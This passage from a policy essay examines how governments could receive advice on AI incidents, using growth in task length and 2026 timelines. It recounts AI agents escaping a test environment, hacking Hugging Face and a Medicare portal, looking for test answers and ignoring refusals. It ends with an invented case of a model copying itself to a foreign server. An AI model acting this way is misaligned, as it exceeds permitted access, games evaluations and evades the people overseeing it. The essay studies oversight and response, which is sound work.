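If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months (about 122 days), the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day study spans almost exactly one doubling. The Pentagon committee's report on 31 January 2027 comes 409 days, or 3.4 doublings, after section 1535 was enacted on 18 December 2025. At that rate, if the best models could complete a one-hour task when Congress asked for the report, their successors could complete a task of about ten hours when it arrived.

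The next table repeats the calculation for two other rates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the average from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

| Period | Growth if length doubles every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of early access for government testers | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
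| 120 days for the Super Intelligence Force | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months for the AI commission Ted Lieu proposed | 17 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 409 days for the Pentagon committee | 24 times | 10 times | 3.8 times |

The range in the bottom row is very wide, and the measure has become less useful as models have improved. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and an early version of Mythos had already reached at least that. METR seems to have no later figure that it considers reliable, so nobody can tell from this measure whether the pace held in the second half of the year. The tasks also come mostly from software work, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

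Some advice also stays useful longer. A forecast of what models can do may be out of date by the time the president reads it, but a rule about who may disconnect a data centre could still work after three doublings. Section 1535 calls for both kinds. The committee could write the longer-lasting advice first and the forecasts just before the deadline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that slow committees are only a small part of the problem. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

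| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI notices some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing the research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a software server, and OpenAI shuts it down | Leaders of the response do not realise how much the agents have been communicating |
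| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, four days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | Hugging Face detects an attack but cannot identify the attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and the police, but still not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests within six hours | OpenAI's security staff |
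| 20 July | The companies compare stolen passwords and keys and find that they match | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

Before 20 July, nobody could have told a president who had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know. The better opportunity for advice came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when a few people on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since said it will define which warning signs staff must report upwards, and who may pause a run or notify outsiders.

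A review before release would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Rosen and Covino noted that the government's testing agreements seem to cover only models intended for public release.

Outside experts then had to wait for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert of 27 June, so an adviser who relied only on the groups' detailed account of the attack could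 learn little about the missed warnings.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

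OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review billions of earlier agent runs. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

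The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs those days from almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released in November after a senator, Fatima Payman, requested them:

- 10 September: OpenAI's email reaches an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public.
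- 11 September: staff read it in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: after a weekend, the agency confirms the flaw, rates the impact as low, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency) and takes the website offline.
- 17 September: the agency briefs the responsible minister's senior advisers.
- 19 September: the minister's staff tell the offices of Marles and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

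By Albanese's dates, OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the break-in, and his office heard of the break-in on day 93, so even a perfect system of advice in Canberra could have saved at most nine days.

Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, also first heard of the incident on 19 September. The agency had told neither of them earlier, so at first it made no difference whether Albanese preferred to consult scientists or generals. When the minister's office asked whether the institute was involved, the agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. That was reasonable for a flaw in an old website, but the agent had also ignored repeated refusals, and the institute might have asked sooner where else the same model had been active.

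On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to require frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly and to create a regulator that can penalise them, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the government had published no draft law or starting date. A reporting deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have removed most of the four weeks after 12 August. Only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened the eight weeks before that date.

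### An information point, a reserve and a rehearsed plan

In Washington, a company with a warning about AI risks could reasonably call the NSA, CAISI, the Treasury or the White House. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to be the single federal point of contact for such information. It would combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and independent testers, and pass warnings to the agencies and firms that need them.

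*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a separate AI Threat Fusion Center that companies would help to govern. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, called the response to Mythos a "pickup game" in which officials and companies improvised the rules. The center would start with biological and other unconventional weapons. It could not use companies' data to punish them, and companies that reported in good faith would have some protection from liability.

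That protection would be important if the intelligence office ran the information point, because the office's director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose links with prosecutors may already discourage companies from reporting. Hersman designed her centre mainly to track hostile people who misuse AI, so it would need a broader remit to deal with a company's own agents.

An information point needs someone on duty too. Services Australia had a security centre that operated 24 hours a day, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. All three alerts at OpenAI, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. A duty officer whose number every developer has would cost very little.

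The government may also lack people who can understand the report. LawAI, a legal research institute, found that most American experts in AI security work outside government, and that even the faster ways of hiring them usually take three to six months. The highest clearances can take more than a year. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, they would grow eightfold in a year. Many experts also own shares or options in AI companies and would be reluctant to sell them for a few weeks of public service.

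LawAI therefore recommends a reserve corps of experts who get clearances in advance, train together and have the kind of job protection military reservists have. The government could also pay some contractors to stay on call. Rosen and Covino would add a council that convenes members of such a corps once an incident passes a set level of severity.

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 2026, ordered a version of this reserve. It gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The office could meet that deadline by starting work, and the memorandum sets no date for the reserve to be ready. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among the practical problems.

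Reservists may also have conflicts of interest through their employers. After an incident at OpenAI, for example, the people who understood the model best would work for OpenAI, and many of the others would work for rivals that might gain from a long halt. Companies may also refuse to lend staff when they most need those people themselves. The reserve should therefore include many people from universities, national laboratories and non-profit groups, even if some know less about the newest models.

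Rehearsals are probably the cheapest remedy. Hersman and LawAI both recommend joint exercises, which would also show whether a plan like Britain's old War Book still worked. A good exercise would begin with an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, preferably on a Saturday. Starting with the news that a model had escaped would not test the judgement that OpenAI's staff got wrong.

### A hypothetical case: a model copies itself

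The following case is invented and serves only to compare the five designs. At nine on a Monday morning, an American company tells the government that a model under training copied itself over the weekend to a rented server in the Netherlands, outside its test environment. Staff have stopped that copy and believe it was the only one, but four hours of their logs are missing. They have paused training and want to restart it on Wednesday.

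The president has no clear legal power to keep the training paused, so he would have to ask. By Tuesday night he must decide whether to ask, whether to have cloud companies search for other copies, and whom to warn. In each case in the table, only one design is assumed to be in use.

| Design | Who hears first | Who checks the claim | Options that reach the president by Tuesday | Who may dissent | What goes on record |
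|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence department and military chiefs | The NSA | NSA analysts, from the company's logs | Hunt for copies, disable the Dutch server, protect military networks | Any member of the Joint Chiefs, by law | Secret advice, with any chief's dissent attached |
| Civilian scientists | A government testing institute | Its researchers, who have tested the company's earlier models | Ask for a longer pause, study the copy, warn the public | The scientists, but with no formal right | A written assessment that states its uncertainties |
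| Standing council | The secretariat | The institute and the NSA, separately | The options of both, with each department's objections | Every member and invited expert | Minutes that name those who disagreed |
| Small group | The chief of staff | Whoever she thinks to call, probably the company | Two or three that the group settles by phone | Anyone whose opinion the president asks for | Perhaps a note of the call |
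| Commission or legislative committee | Its chair, days later unless a law requires notice | Its staff, by questioning witnesses | None | Any member, in public | Transcripts, documents and a report |

The small group would be fastest. The chief of staff could have the company's chief executive on the phone by ten and a decision from the president by noon. If another copy were spreading, those hours would matter a great deal. But the chief executive, who wants to restart on Wednesday, might be the only person on the call who understood what the missing logs meant.

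The NSA would probably be best at finding other copies. It might also want to disable the Dutch server immediately, which could destroy evidence of what the model did there and anger an ally. The scientists would want the server left intact. They would quickly see that the missing logs undermine the company's assurance, but they might not know that the armed forces are running an earlier version of the same model.

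In a council, the scientists and the NSA would hear each other's concerns before either acted. The secretariat would need most of Monday to collect two assessments, so the president might not meet the council until Tuesday afternoon. If ministers had approved a plan beforehand, officials could start searching for copies on Monday morning, and only the request for a longer pause would have to wait for the president.

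A legislative committee could do little by Tuesday. It could have helped earlier by passing a law that required the company to call on Saturday, and it could later find out who had known what, as Payman did in Australia.

Suppose a cloud provider finds a second copy on Thursday, made during the missing four hours. If the president had accepted the company's assurance by phone, the training would already have restarted, and his staff might have no record of who had doubted it. If he had received a written dissent about the logs on Tuesday, he might have asked the company to wait, and on Thursday he would know who had raised the doubt and call them first.
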